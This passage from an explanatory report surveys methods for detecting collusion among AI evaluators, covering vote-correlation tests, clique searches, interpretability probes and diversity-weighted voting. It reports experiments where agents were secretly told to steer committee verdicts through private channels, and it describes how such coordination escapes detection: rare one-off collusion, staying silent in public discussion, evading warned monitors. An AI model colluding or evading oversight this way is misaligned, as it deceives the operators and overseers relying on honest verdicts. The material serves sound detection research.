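Collusion is much easier to detect when evidence other than the vote correlations already points to a particular pair. If a complaint names one pair in advance, 70 shared votes may be enough to detect a phi of 0.3. But the operator can't search all the pairs, pick the most suspicious one, and test it on the same votes as if it had been the only candidate.

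Random panels make collusion harder, but they also make it harder to detect. When each item goes to nine evaluators from a pool of 200, a given pair serves together on about one item in 550. The market would have to process about 170,000 items before the average pair shared 310 votes. Colluders that steer themselves towards the same work, like the reviewers in Zhou and colleagues' simulated conference, would build up a shared record faster.

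An operator can speed this up by giving every evaluator the same 310 test items with known answers. This takes 62,000 votes, compared with about 1.5 million for the random panels. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of methods for checking paid online workers, lists planted items with known answers as one way to detect colluders. The items must be indistinguishable from ordinary work, because a coalition that recognised them could vote honestly on them.

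The operator can also use the shuffles to correct for testing many pairs. For each shuffle, the operator records the highest correlation among all 19,900 pairs, then flags only real pairs whose correlation exceeds 95% of those maximums. If nobody is coordinating, this leaves about a 5% chance of flagging anyone. A thousand shuffles are enough for this method, while even ten thousand cannot establish a probability as low as 1 in 400,000 for one pair.

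This approach also avoids treating the pairs as independent. Each evaluator belongs to 199 pairs, so one unusual voting record can affect many correlations. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) faced the same problem when it compared the transaction histories of blockchain wallets. A sample of 300 Sybil wallets yields 44,850 pairs that are not independent, so the study drew ten samples and based its significance test on the ten overall results. In every sample, the Sybil wallets resembled one another more than ordinary wallets did.

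### From suspicious pairs to groups

The operator can treat each evaluator as a point and draw a line between each flagged pair. A clique is a set of points in which every point connects to every other. A ring whose members all vote together should form a clique, while false flags tend to be scattered.

LSAC's *Test Security*, a collection of research from the organisation that runs the US law school admission test, includes a method that searches for unusually large cliques of examinees with similar answers. According to its summary, the method has good power to detect moderate to high amounts of collusion and is remarkably robust to the problem of comparing many pairs.

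Suppose the operator uses a lenient threshold that wrongly flags 1% of pairs. With 200 evaluators, this produces about 199 false flags. If those flags fall independently, they will form about 1.3 cliques of three (groups in which every pair is flagged), but the chance of even one clique of four is only about 1 in 15,000. Requiring a clique of four therefore lets the operator use weaker evidence about each pair. At a phi of 0.3, about 170 shared votes would give a 95% chance of flagging each coordinated pair. The stricter threshold would need 310 shared votes for an 80% chance.

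A ring of four voters has six pairs, and if the test misses the correlation in one pair, the four no longer form a clique. Allowing a few missing lines between voters would catch more rings. Grouping everyone connected by a chain of lines could be unfair, because if A copies B on one kind of work and B copies C on another, A and C may have no connection.

Besides the names of the voters in a cluster, investigators need to know which items the cluster got wrong, who submitted them, and whether the errors were approvals or rejections. If most of A and B's 24 joint errors were approvals of one seller's programs, that would suggest favouritism. If the errors were spread across many sellers but involved the same obscure bug, they would suggest a shared weakness.

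When evaluators judge one another, the operator can also look for favouritism directly. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network in which AI models answer questions and rank one another's answers. Its defences include looking for models that always rank certain others highly and comparing rankings with correct answers that were held back.

### When the right answers are unknown

In most markets, the operator knows few of the right answers. Using the majority verdict as a substitute fails when a coalition wins the vote. If five colluders approve a bad program and four honest evaluators reject it, all four honest evaluators are counted as wrong on the same vote. After enough such votes, they would look like colluders.

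Another difficulty with correlating the votes themselves is that good evaluators tend to agree when they judge the same work. The two honest evaluators in the earlier payment example, each right 80% of the time, agreed on 68% of items, so their votes had a correlation of 0.36. If A and B's errors have a phi of 0.5, they will agree on 84% of items and their votes will have a correlation of 0.68. In a table where nearly every other pair is at 0.36, A and B stand out even though nobody knows which votes were right.

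Evaluators differ in accuracy, so a real table would be less uniform. Each evaluator has one number that reflects how closely its votes follow the truth. If errors are independent, the correlation between any two evaluators is the product of their numbers, so an evaluator at 0.6 and another at 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.48. Pairs that depart from this pattern have some connection beyond the work they are judging.

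Researchers developed methods of this kind for training data labelled by many unreliable sources, such as simple rules and weak classifiers. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) introduced a method for finding which sources depend on one another. It took 15 seconds for 100 sources, while an existing approach took over 40 minutes. *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) used robust principal component analysis, which separates a table into a simple pattern and a few exceptions. Under suitable conditions, the number of unlabelled items this method needs grows more slowly than the number of sources.

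*Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) takes the opposite view, that collusion cannot be detected without ground truth. The two positions are compatible because the correlation methods assume that most of the pool is independent and reasonably accurate, and under that assumption they can find a few dependent evaluators. If most evaluators coordinate, their votes form the overall pattern and the honest evaluators look like the exceptions. No analysis of the votes alone can rule that out. The paper's solution is to pay for a trusted but expensive answer on some of the tasks, and it trains a program to decide when.

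### Comparing votes with known model answers

An operator without the right answers may still know what a popular AI model would answer. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses this knowledge to find people who were paid for their own judgment but submitted a model's answers instead. These workers agree strongly with one another, so a scheme that rewards agreement can rank them above honest workers.

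The method adds a condition to the earlier payment scheme, which subtracts workers' agreement on unrelated questions from their agreement on shared ones. The requester first runs a model on the questions, then compares workers' answers only across questions to which the model gave the same answer. Two workers who copy the model will agree on unrelated questions as often as on shared ones, so their points cancel out.

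For example, suppose honest workers are right 80% of the time, the model is right 70% of the time, all their errors are independent, and half of the correct answers are "yes".

| Pair of workers | Average score without the model's answers | Average score with them |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Two workers copying the model | 0.50 | 0 |

Honest workers lose a little because the model's answers account for some of their agreement, while the two workers who copied the model lose everything, as long as the requester has the same answers they copied.

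In practice, a requester would have to generate its own answers, perhaps with a different model from the one the cheats used. Zhang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, on labelling offensive comments and choosing between AI-written answers. Two sets of answers from one model remained correlated even after the researchers accounted for a third set from the same model. But human workers still had more in common with one another than with the model, provided the requester used the same model as the cheats. This weaker condition is enough to catch workers who copy the model outright or guess at random on some questions.

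To test detection, the researchers replaced some of the workers in real datasets with simulated cheats. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen genuine worker above a randomly chosen cheat. On the preference data, the new method scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.70 for the older version, which ignored the model's answers. At the 10th percentile of the trials, the new method scored 0.77 and the older version 0.43, which is worse than guessing. On the three labelling tasks for offensive comments, the improvement was only 0.01 or 0.02. Sampling model answers for half of the questions was usually enough to beat the older version.

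Workers who combine their own judgment with the model's answers are harder to catch. For example, a worker might answer "yes" whenever either their own judgment or the model's answer is "yes". Zhang and colleagues prove that workers who do this can score higher than honest workers in some cases, and say that detecting every kind of cheating may require a substantial number of verified answers.

An operator of a panel of AI evaluators could use the same idea to allow for evaluators that run on the same model, even though the panel has no human judgment to recover. It would run that model itself on each item, then check whether the evaluators' votes were still correlated among items where its own copy gave the same verdict. Honest copies should lose much of their correlation, while a ring that approved work the model would normally reject should keep more of it. Zhang and colleagues did not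 test this use, but they found that copies remain correlated after the adjustment, so an operator would need to measure how much correlation honest copies usually retain.

### When the pattern of agreement matters more than the count

Correlations can also change what a panel's votes say about the work. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from the physics of magnets, in which each atom tends to align with its neighbours. For votes J, where 1 means approve and 0 means reject, the probability of a pattern is

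P(J | y) ∝ exp( Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ )

Here y is the true quality of the work, hⱼ is judge j's own tendency to approve, and Wⱼₖ is the link between judges j and k, with each pair counted once. A positive link makes joint approval more likely than it would be from the judges' separate tendencies alone, and a negative link makes it less likely. The values of hⱼ and Wⱼₖ may differ between good and bad work.

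In one constructed example, judge 1 rejects an item while judges 2 and 3 approve it. A calculation that uses each judge's approval rates but assumes the judges vote independently gives a 96.8% chance that the item is good. Accounting for the correlations between their votes reduces that to 3.8%. Judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike and judge 2 usually differs from both, so this combination of votes is rare for bad items, but it is about 25 times rarer for good ones.

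The example is extreme. Judges 1 and 3 do worse than chance, each approving over 90% of bad work and under 30% of good work, and the pattern appears on only about one item in 400.

The paper also proves that links between judges can matter even when every judge is better than chance. Suppose about 35% of judges approve any bad item. Their votes on good items are linked, so 90% approve a good item four times out of five and 90% reject it the rest of the time. With a large panel, a 90% rejection then indicates a good item, because only about 65% of judges reject a bad one. If half of all items are good, a majority vote misjudges 10% of all items however large the panel is, while a rule that uses the size of the majority can judge nearly all of them correctly.

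The researchers tested the idea with ten judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate. They fitted the models without the correct answers, which they used only to measure accuracy.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted majority | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
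| Ising model, same links for good and bad items | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising model, different links for good and bad items | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

These gains came from judges that nobody had told to collude. A coalition could make the estimated links out of date by changing its behaviour, and the experiments did not test that.

For detection, the links have an advantage over ordinary correlations because each one takes the other judges' votes into account. If B and C both copy A, their votes will be correlated, but the model can estimate little or no direct link between them because A's votes explain the correlation. Balasubramanian and colleagues propose testing whether each link differs from zero and whether links are stronger on one kind of work than on another. The links were nearly four times as strong overall for one kind of summary as for the other, so a test that mixed the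 two could miss much of the dependence.

The strongest link in all three tasks was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two models from the same company, so a strong link may only show that two models are closely related. The method also needs more data as the pool grows. A pool of ten judges has 45 links to estimate, while a pool of 200 has 19,900, or twice that if the links differ between good and bad work.

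### What bid-rigging cases established

Economists used the same approach to look for cartels before anyone applied it to AI evaluators. In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Bajari and Ye (2003) studied firms bidding for road maintenance contracts in the American Midwest, where some owners had earlier been punished for bid rigging. They subtracted the part of each bid explained by factors such as distance, workload and local experience, then correlated what was left for 23 pairs of firms. Four pairs had correlations that were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one, and only two would have remained after a correction for 23 comparisons. All four correlations were negative, as they might be if one firm bid high whenever its partner was meant to win, so a search for positive correlations would have missed them. Evaluators that took turns approving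 a seller's work could also produce negative correlations. Earlier studies had found correlated bids in cartels already known from court records, which supports using the test to find suspects. But Bajari and Ye initially flagged many more pairs, because they left out firms' experience in each state until contractors pointed out the omission. Finally, they compared the profit margins that collusion would imply with what industry experts considered plausible, and concluded that the firms were probably competing.

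## What vote correlations cannot show

Bajari and Ye dropped most of their suspects once they allowed for ordinary reasons why two firms' bids might move together. With AI evaluators, there is nearly always an ordinary reason for votes to move together, because honest models make many of the same mistakes.

Evaluators A and B, from the earlier example, were each wrong on 40 of 200 items and shared 24 errors. Unrelated evaluators would have shared about 8. But the honest judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average phi of 0.391, and two evaluators with that correlation would be expected to share

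200 × (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.391 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 20.5 errors

with a standard deviation of 4.3. The observed 24 is less than one standard deviation above that. Fixing each evaluator's total at 40 errors, as the shuffle test does, narrows the standard deviation to about 2.5, and 24 is still only 1.4 standard deviations too high. A record that looked nearly impossible by chance is ordinary for two honest models.

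An operator could treat 0.391 as normal and look for pairs above it, but that takes far more data. In a pool with 19,900 pairs, distinguishing a phi of 0.5 from zero takes about 100 shared votes per pair, while distinguishing it from 0.391 takes about 1,600. Honest pairs in the same panel also ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, and two evaluators at 0.60 would share about 27 errors. A coalition with a phi of 0.5 falls within that range, so it would not stand out however many votes the operator collected.

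The normal level of correlation between honest evaluators may also rise over time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among models that were individually more accurate. If that pattern holds for future models, a threshold based on today's evaluators will wrongly flag a growing number of honest pairs as evaluators improve.

### Two causes, one voting record

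Suppose A and B are both wrong on 22 of the 200 items, and each independently has a 10% chance of being wrong on any other item. Each then makes about 40 errors, and they share about 24, as in the example. The 22 items might contain a bug that neither model can detect, or they might come from a seller who paid both evaluators to approve them. If the same items are affected in both cases, the two explanations give every possible voting record the same probability, so nothing calculated from the votes can distinguish them.

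Knowing who submitted the 22 items may not show whether the evaluators colluded, because one seller's programs may share code that both models misread. Running the suspected model on the same items helps only if the operator knows which model each evaluator runs. A coalition whose members all run the same model can also pass off coordinated false votes as model errors, provided the model would plausibly make those errors.

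Searching for groups does not remove the ambiguity either. Cliques of four flagged evaluators are rare when false flags are scattered at random, but honest models make correlated errors. In the main test of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent voting would have produced fewer than one such item. Before adjusting for difficulty, even the least correlated pair would have been flagged under the strict threshold for 19,900 pairs, so the whole honest panel would have formed one clique.

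### Why most flagged pairs are honest

Coordinated pairs are also rare. In the earlier pool of 200 evaluators, a coalition of five accounts for only 10 of the 19,900 pairs. A test that catches 90% of coordinated pairs (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would find 9 of those 10 but also flag about 199 honest pairs, so only about 4% of the flagged pairs would be coordinated.

| Test | Coordinated pairs flagged | Honest pairs flagged | Flags that are right |
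|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms | 9 | 199 | 4% |
| 0.1% false alarms | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Almost no chance false alarms, but 20 honest evaluators share a model | 9 | 190 | 5% |

The last row shows the harder problem. A stricter threshold and more votes can remove nearly all the flags that arise by chance. But 20 honest evaluators running one model form 190 pairs, and if their errors are as correlated as the coalition's, any threshold that flags the coalition will flag those pairs too. The honest evaluators also form a larger clique than the coalition.

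All three rows assume that a coalition exists. If only one pool in ten contains a coalition, fewer than 0.5% of the flags from the 1% test will be correct.

The same flag can be strong evidence if there was a reason to suspect the pair beforehand. This test is 90 times as likely to flag a coordinated pair as an honest one. Suppose someone who had not seen the votes complained about two evaluators, and the complaint implies a 10% chance that they are colluding. A flag raises that chance to 91%. Again, this holds only if the two do not share a model.

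Errors in a test's construction can also produce false flags. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analysed the edits AI agents made to a wiki. A subtle error in the analysis made collusion look highly significant, with a p-value of about 0.0005. After the correction, the main pattern was agents following up their own edits. Agents did coordinate, since 53 of them recreated deleted content and some deliberately relayed messages, but the overall statistic mostly measured something other than this coordination.

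A shuffle test for evaluators could easily go wrong in a similar way. If a model's provider releases a faulty update, every evaluator running that model may make a burst of errors in the same week. Shuffling each evaluator's errors across the whole year breaks up these bursts, so the overlap in the real data looks like coordination. To avoid this, the operator would have to shuffle errors within short periods, which leaves fewer ways to rearrange them.

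### Rare and short-lived coordination

Correlation cannot be calculated from a single vote. If nine evaluators coordinate only once, on the most valuable contract of the year, they leave just one unanimous verdict. If honest errors were independent, a unanimous wrong verdict would be strong evidence of collusion, because nine evaluators who are each wrong 30% of the time would all be wrong together on about one item in 50,000. But in the panel of nine honest judges, who were wrong about as often, all nine were wrong together on about one item in 20.

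If a coalition votes honestly most of the time, its members' votes show only a weak correlation from collusion. The table assumes that two evaluators coordinate on the wrong verdict for a small share of items, and that on the rest each is independently wrong 20% of the time.

| Share of items with coordination | Resulting phi | Shared votes needed when testing 19,900 pairs | Coordinated errors by then |
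|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 2% | 0.07 | 5,300 | 110 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 20,000 | 200 |

The last column shows that coordinating less often lets a pair pass more bad work before the test is likely to detect the pair. These figures are optimistic because they assume that honest evaluators' votes are uncorrelated. A phi of 0.07 would be lower than that of any pair in the honest panel.

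Planted items with known answers are less useful for detecting collusion than they seem. If two evaluators coordinate only on one seller's work, they will judge the planted items honestly, even when they cannot recognise them as tests, because they have nothing to gain by misjudging them.

Vote correlations also cannot link an abandoned evaluator to the new one its owner registers, because the new one starts with no voting record and the two never vote on the same item. Linking them takes evidence about ownership or payments, which the votes do not contain. Shared votes build up so slowly on random panels that an owner may abandon an account long before the test could detect it.

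Coordination can also happen outside the platform, as it apparently did with the conference reviewers' bids. A record without suspicious messages is therefore weak evidence of innocence, even for agents that need to talk to coordinate.

### Monitors that look beyond the votes

Since votes are ambiguous, researchers have tried reading the agents' discussions or examining the models directly with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally while it writes (its activations). *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* reported that probes could separate colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) investigated what such probes had learned.

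Mohsin and Rahman measured each monitor by AUROC, another name for the AUC that Zhang and colleagues used. It is the chance that a colluding case gets a higher suspicion score than an honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A monitor with a good AUROC can still be useless as an alarm, so they also reported how many collusion attempts each monitor caught when it was allowed to flag only 1% of honest discussions.

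In the main experiment, committees of three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then chose between two options, only one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 discussions, some agents received a secret instruction to steer the committee towards the other option without being noticed. When two or more agents received the instruction, they also had a private channel that the monitors could not read. In 412 of these discussions, every colluder voted as instructed.

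A rule that used only the votes, flagging any vote for the colluders' option, scored 0.990. It scored this high because Mohsin and Rahman, like the earlier study, defined successful collusion as every colluder voting for that option. The rule detected nothing before the vote. Two AI judges that read the public discussion scored 0.97 after the vote, but only 0.67 before it, when the test also included failed attempts. At the 1% limit on false alarms, the better judge caught a quarter of all attempts.

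The vote rule would do worse in a market, where nobody tells the monitor which verdict the colluders wanted. A second experiment came closer to that setting. Review boards decided whether to accept code with a hidden flaw, such as a password written into the program, and the colluders pushed for approval. Because honest boards sometimes approved the flawed code too, a vote for it no longer proved collusion. The rule's AUROC was still 0.98, but it caught only 15% of attempts at the 1% limit.

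#### Instructions and decisions

Probes did much better before the vote, with the best one catching 86% of attempts at the 1% limit. To find out why, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same secret instruction, along with a note that they had decided to refuse. A monitor that detects collusion should not flag these agents.

| Monitor | Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained by the earlier study's method | Colluders and refusers | 0.46 |
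| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | Colluders and refusers | 1.00 |
| The same probe, with the instruction and private messages removed | Colluders and refusers | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | Colluders and refusers | 0.93 |
| The same probe, with the instruction and private messages removed | Colluders and refusers | 0.73 |

The earlier method could not distinguish colluders from refusers. A second published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt because its code was unavailable, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Mohsin and Rahman's own best probe seemed to separate the two groups perfectly, but it relied mostly on the text of the instruction and the note about refusing. It also flagged 59% of the discussions in which agents received the instruction but never acted on it. The probe performed worse when the instruction was removed. This may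 be partly because the resulting text was unfamiliar, though the same change hurt the probe trained on choices less.

For that last probe, the researchers gave every agent the same instruction and said that joining was its own decision. The probe learned to separate agents that joined from those that refused, so it could not rely on the instruction. The result shows that a model's activations contain some trace of the decision. But the probe was a weak monitor, catching at most 45% of attempts at the 1% limit, and training it on more examples did not help.

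Monitors that read only text had a different problem. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that used every agent's supported option in every round, but it caught only 5% of attempts at the 1% limit. Most of the attempts without public argument failed, so the 57% figure overstates the share of successful attempts that the monitors missed.

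The researchers also trained a collusive goal into some models' weights, without mentioning it in any instruction. Their best probe separated these models from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At the threshold set in the main experiment, it flagged every colluding group but also 21% to 28% of the honest ones. The probe trained on choices flagged no honest groups and only 14% of the colluding ones. Probes might therefore help find evaluators with a hidden goal if someone resets the threshold using honest evaluators on the same task.

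Probes are less useful for detecting collusion that develops unprompted. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to the records from Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiment, it scored 0.50, no better than guessing. A simple classifier that counted words scored 0.89, because many of those agents had openly agreed to break the rule. Warning agents about the monitor also made the probe less effective. With one way of combining the probe's scores, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71% after a warning, and to 55% when the colluders were told to evade the monitor.

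Mohsin and Rahman recommend scoring every attempt, including those that fail, before the outcome is known. The honest examples should include agents that received the instruction and refused it. Researchers should repeat the test without the instruction, and with agents that made different choices after the same prompt. They also recommend comparing the monitor with two simpler ones, a classifier that sees only details such as message length, and the best possible reader of the public record. In their tests, a classifier using message length and three similar details scored 0.883 against agents with no instruction, but only 0.542 against refusers. A monitor also needs a test on a goal that no prompt mentions, results at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, and a new threshold for each task.

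Tests based on vote correlation need equivalent controls. Honest evaluators running the same model serve the same purpose as the refusers, because a careless test would mistake their correlated votes for collusion. A detector tested only on coalitions and on honest evaluators running different models could score almost perfectly just by detecting shared models.

Few marketplaces could use the probes, which require every agent's activations. Companies that sell access to closed models do not normally supply activations. All the agents in these experiments ran Qwen or Mistral models, whose weights are public.

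### Evidence that passes every separate check

Research on AI debate shows why testing each evaluator's accuracy and admitting only the good ones is not enough to avoid the problem. In a debate, two AI systems argue over an answer so that a person needs to judge only a small part of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. The first system then picks an estimate to dispute.

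An honest system can be sure of winning only if its argument survives small errors in its smaller claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an argument exists if every question has enough independent pieces of supporting evidence. They caution that verifying this independence requires some outside knowledge of where the evidence came from, and can't be done by asking the human judge more questions.

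*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an online post, examines what happens when evidence is not independent, and its argument applies directly to a panel of evaluators. Suppose nine evaluators are each wrong on 10% of items. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 0.09% of items. If a shared blind spot makes them all wrong on the same items, the majority is wrong on 10%, and adding more evaluators with the same blind spot does not help. Testing the evaluators one at a time would show 90% accuracy in both cases.

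The post also looks for the most damage a given correlation could do. For a very large panel of interchangeable evaluators, each wrong with probability e below one half, and with correlation ρ between any two, a standard inequality limits the majority's error rate to

ρe(1 − e) / [ρe(1 − e) + (½ − e)²]

With e = 0.1 and ρ = 0.39, the limit is 18%, almost twice the error rate of one evaluator. The panel reaches it if slightly more than half of the evaluators are wrong on 18% of items and hardly any are wrong on the rest. This is worse than a blind spot shared by every evaluator, which the post describes, not quite correctly, as the worst case. Once a majority is wrong on an item, further errors on that item don't raise the panel's error rate.

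Much smaller correlations can go unnoticed. At ρ = 0.01, detecting the correlation in one pair chosen in advance would take about 62,000 shared votes, yet even an unlimited number of evaluators provides no more information than 100 independent ones. This matters little for an ordinary panel, since the formula still caps the majority's error rate at about 0.6%. It matters more for a mathematical guarantee that requires errors to shrink towards zero as evidence accumulates.

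The post proposes estimating the correlation from past cases and refusing to rely on a majority when the resulting limit is too high. This requires a long record, and an adversary could behave well while the record builds up. The author says no specialist in debate had checked the argument. Still, the operator does not need to know why the evaluators agree, which is an advantage over trying to identify colluders. A correlation can be a good reason to ask for another opinion before releasing the money, even if it would be poor grounds for confiscating a deposit.

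### Giving less weight to voters who agree

Diversity-weighted voting applies a similar discount to individual voters. *Coordination is Self-Defeating* (2026), posted in May on ethresear.ch, a forum for research on the blockchain Ethereum, proposed it for the validators that maintain blockchains. Yusuf (2026), in *Coordination Collapse and the Optimality of Silence*, developed the idea in August. Each validator's stake is multiplied by

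d = 1 − corr(M, M̄)

where M is a record of the validator's recent behaviour and M̄ is the average record of all validators. A validator whose record has a correlation of 0.9 with the average keeps a tenth of its voting weight. Both posts claim to prove that a coalition loses all its power as its coordination becomes perfect.

The proof treats coalition members' similarity to one another as similarity to the average of the whole pool, which is what the formula measures for each validator. The two are the same only if the coalition dominates the average. When honest evaluators are in the majority and agree because they are right, they are closest to the average.

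The table applies Yusuf's formula to the voting records of a hypothetical panel of nine evaluators with equal stakes, where half of all items are good. Six evaluators are honest and make independent errors. The other three always vote together, approving half of the items for reasons unrelated to quality. Without the formula, these three would have 33% of the voting weight.

| Accuracy of honest evaluators | Weight of each honest evaluator (d) | Weight of each colluder (d) | Colluders' share of the vote |
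|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.49 | 46% |
| 95% | 0.19 | 0.52 | 57% |
| 100% | 0.11 | 0.55 | 72% |

The coalition therefore gains power as the honest evaluators become more accurate. Once the honest evaluators are right 95% of the time, three colluders out of nine control the result. The May version compares validators with the median instead of the mean, and in the last row it would give the honest evaluators no weight. This problem might be smaller for blockchain validators, because their records also include details such as vote timing, which can differ even when the votes agree.

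The formula also gives extra weight to bad judgment. If eight evaluators are right 90% of the time and a ninth votes at random, the ninth gets almost five times the weight of each of the others. Under the definition in *Coordination is Self-Defeating*, a validator loses weight by moving closer to the average. This contradicts the post's argument that honesty is the best strategy because a dishonest validator gains weight by moving closer to the honest group.

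Yusuf calls the penalty on honest agreement "the most serious objection" to the scheme. He responds by subtracting the behaviour honest validators share before calculating the correlations. He describes this step as heuristic, meaning he has no proof that it works.

The subtraction works well in the example if the operator knows the right answers. When the honest evaluators are 90% accurate, removing the effect of the right answers cuts the colluders' share from 46% to 6%. But an operator that knew the right answers would not need the vote, and one that does not know them has to estimate the honest part from the votes themselves, which fails if a coalition dominates the pool. If the six honest evaluators all run one model and make identical mistakes, the errors left after the subtraction look like coordination, and the colluders' share is 44% even when the operator knows every answer.

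Yusuf's evidence does not resolve this. He applied the weights to Ethereum and reported that three large companies and services, with 57.2% of the stake, would keep only 15.7% of the voting weight. But the stakes and values of d that he lists imply that they would keep between 22% and 32%. Perfectly coordinated cartels never succeeded in his simulated attacks, but the reported results do not show how much weight honest voters lose when they agree.

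Neither post solves the problem of rare coordination. *Coordination is Self-Defeating* concedes that validators with independent histories could coordinate once before their weights fell, but argues that their preparations would leave traces. It gives a formula that puts the chance of detection at 63% after 1,000 recorded events and 99.3% after 5,000. The formula depends only on the length of the record, and the post gives no data to support it. A private agreement to vote together once might leave no trace in any number of earlier votes. Yusuf adds that one owner could run many accounts that behave slightly differently until they coordinate, and he has no proof that a 28-day record would limit the damage.

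*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* weighted AI judges' votes to minimise correlated errors, using the correct answers to set the weights. On one task this recovered 21% of the accuracy the panel had lost through dependence between judges, but on another it did worse than a simple majority. Balasubramanian and colleagues got better results by modelling the links between judges, so correlations can sometimes be used to improve a verdict. But reweighting can only use the judgments a panel already contains, so it cannot reveal a bug that every evaluator misses.

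## Drawing evaluators from different model providers

If every evaluator on a panel misses a bug, no way of counting their votes can reveal it. But an operator can change the panel by drawing evaluators from several model providers. A mixed pool is supposed to reduce shared mistakes, prevent one provider's fault or bias from deciding the vote, and make coordination harder. Each claim needs its own evidence, because two models can make quite different mistakes and still both approve whatever their owner tells them to.

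### Nine judges from seven families

The panel of nine honest judges that earlier sections used for comparison already drew on seven providers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple used two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. He also ran the panel on three other tasks.

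The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member and that of a simulated panel in which the same judges made independent errors. The last column gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel's votes.

| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
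| Sentence pairs, main test | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs, second source | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel's 0.2-point lead in the main test is within the margin of error, and the panel did worse than its best member on the other three tasks.

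Pairs of judges from different companies were only slightly less correlated, with an average phi of 0.389, than the two pairs from the same company, which averaged 0.436. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

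Some of these shared errors may have occurred because the judges read the instructions the same way. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5% of the items. But ambiguity can't explain all of these errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are well behind current ones, so the exact figures may not hold for a panel assembled today.

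In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues found a clearer provider effect, with errors substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. According to Kohli, the study covered more than 350 models, and on some benchmarks they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. But some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and would attract any competent model. Kohli's panel had only two same-company pairs, too few to measure the provider's effect well. Both studies are consistent with a modest benefit from mixing providers that still leaves errors far from independent.

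Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev. A second decision model, from another vendor and with a different base model, made correlated errors on six of seven panels. The judges may all have applied the scoring guide too literally or learned the same habits in training, but the data were not enough to tell these causes apart.

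### Counting independent votes

The effective number of votes comes from comparing how much two panels' averages vary. Suppose k evaluators have the same error rate, and score each error as 1 and each correct vote as 0. If one evaluator's score has variance v and errors are independent, the panel's average has variance v/k. If every pair of evaluators has correlation φ, each evaluator also shares some of its variation with the other k − 1, and the variance of the average rises to

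(v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ]

A panel of n independent evaluators would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so a panel with this level of correlation could never be worth more than about 2.6 votes. The first five judges provided 1.96 votes, and the other four added only 0.22. Cutting the average φ to 0.20 would raise the value of nine judges to 3.5 votes, more than any number of judges could provide at the original correlation.

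Other panels are less correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. At that level, the ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 4.8. Still, in up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored shared errors. An operator therefore has to measure the correlation in its own panel on its own kind of work. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to do this.

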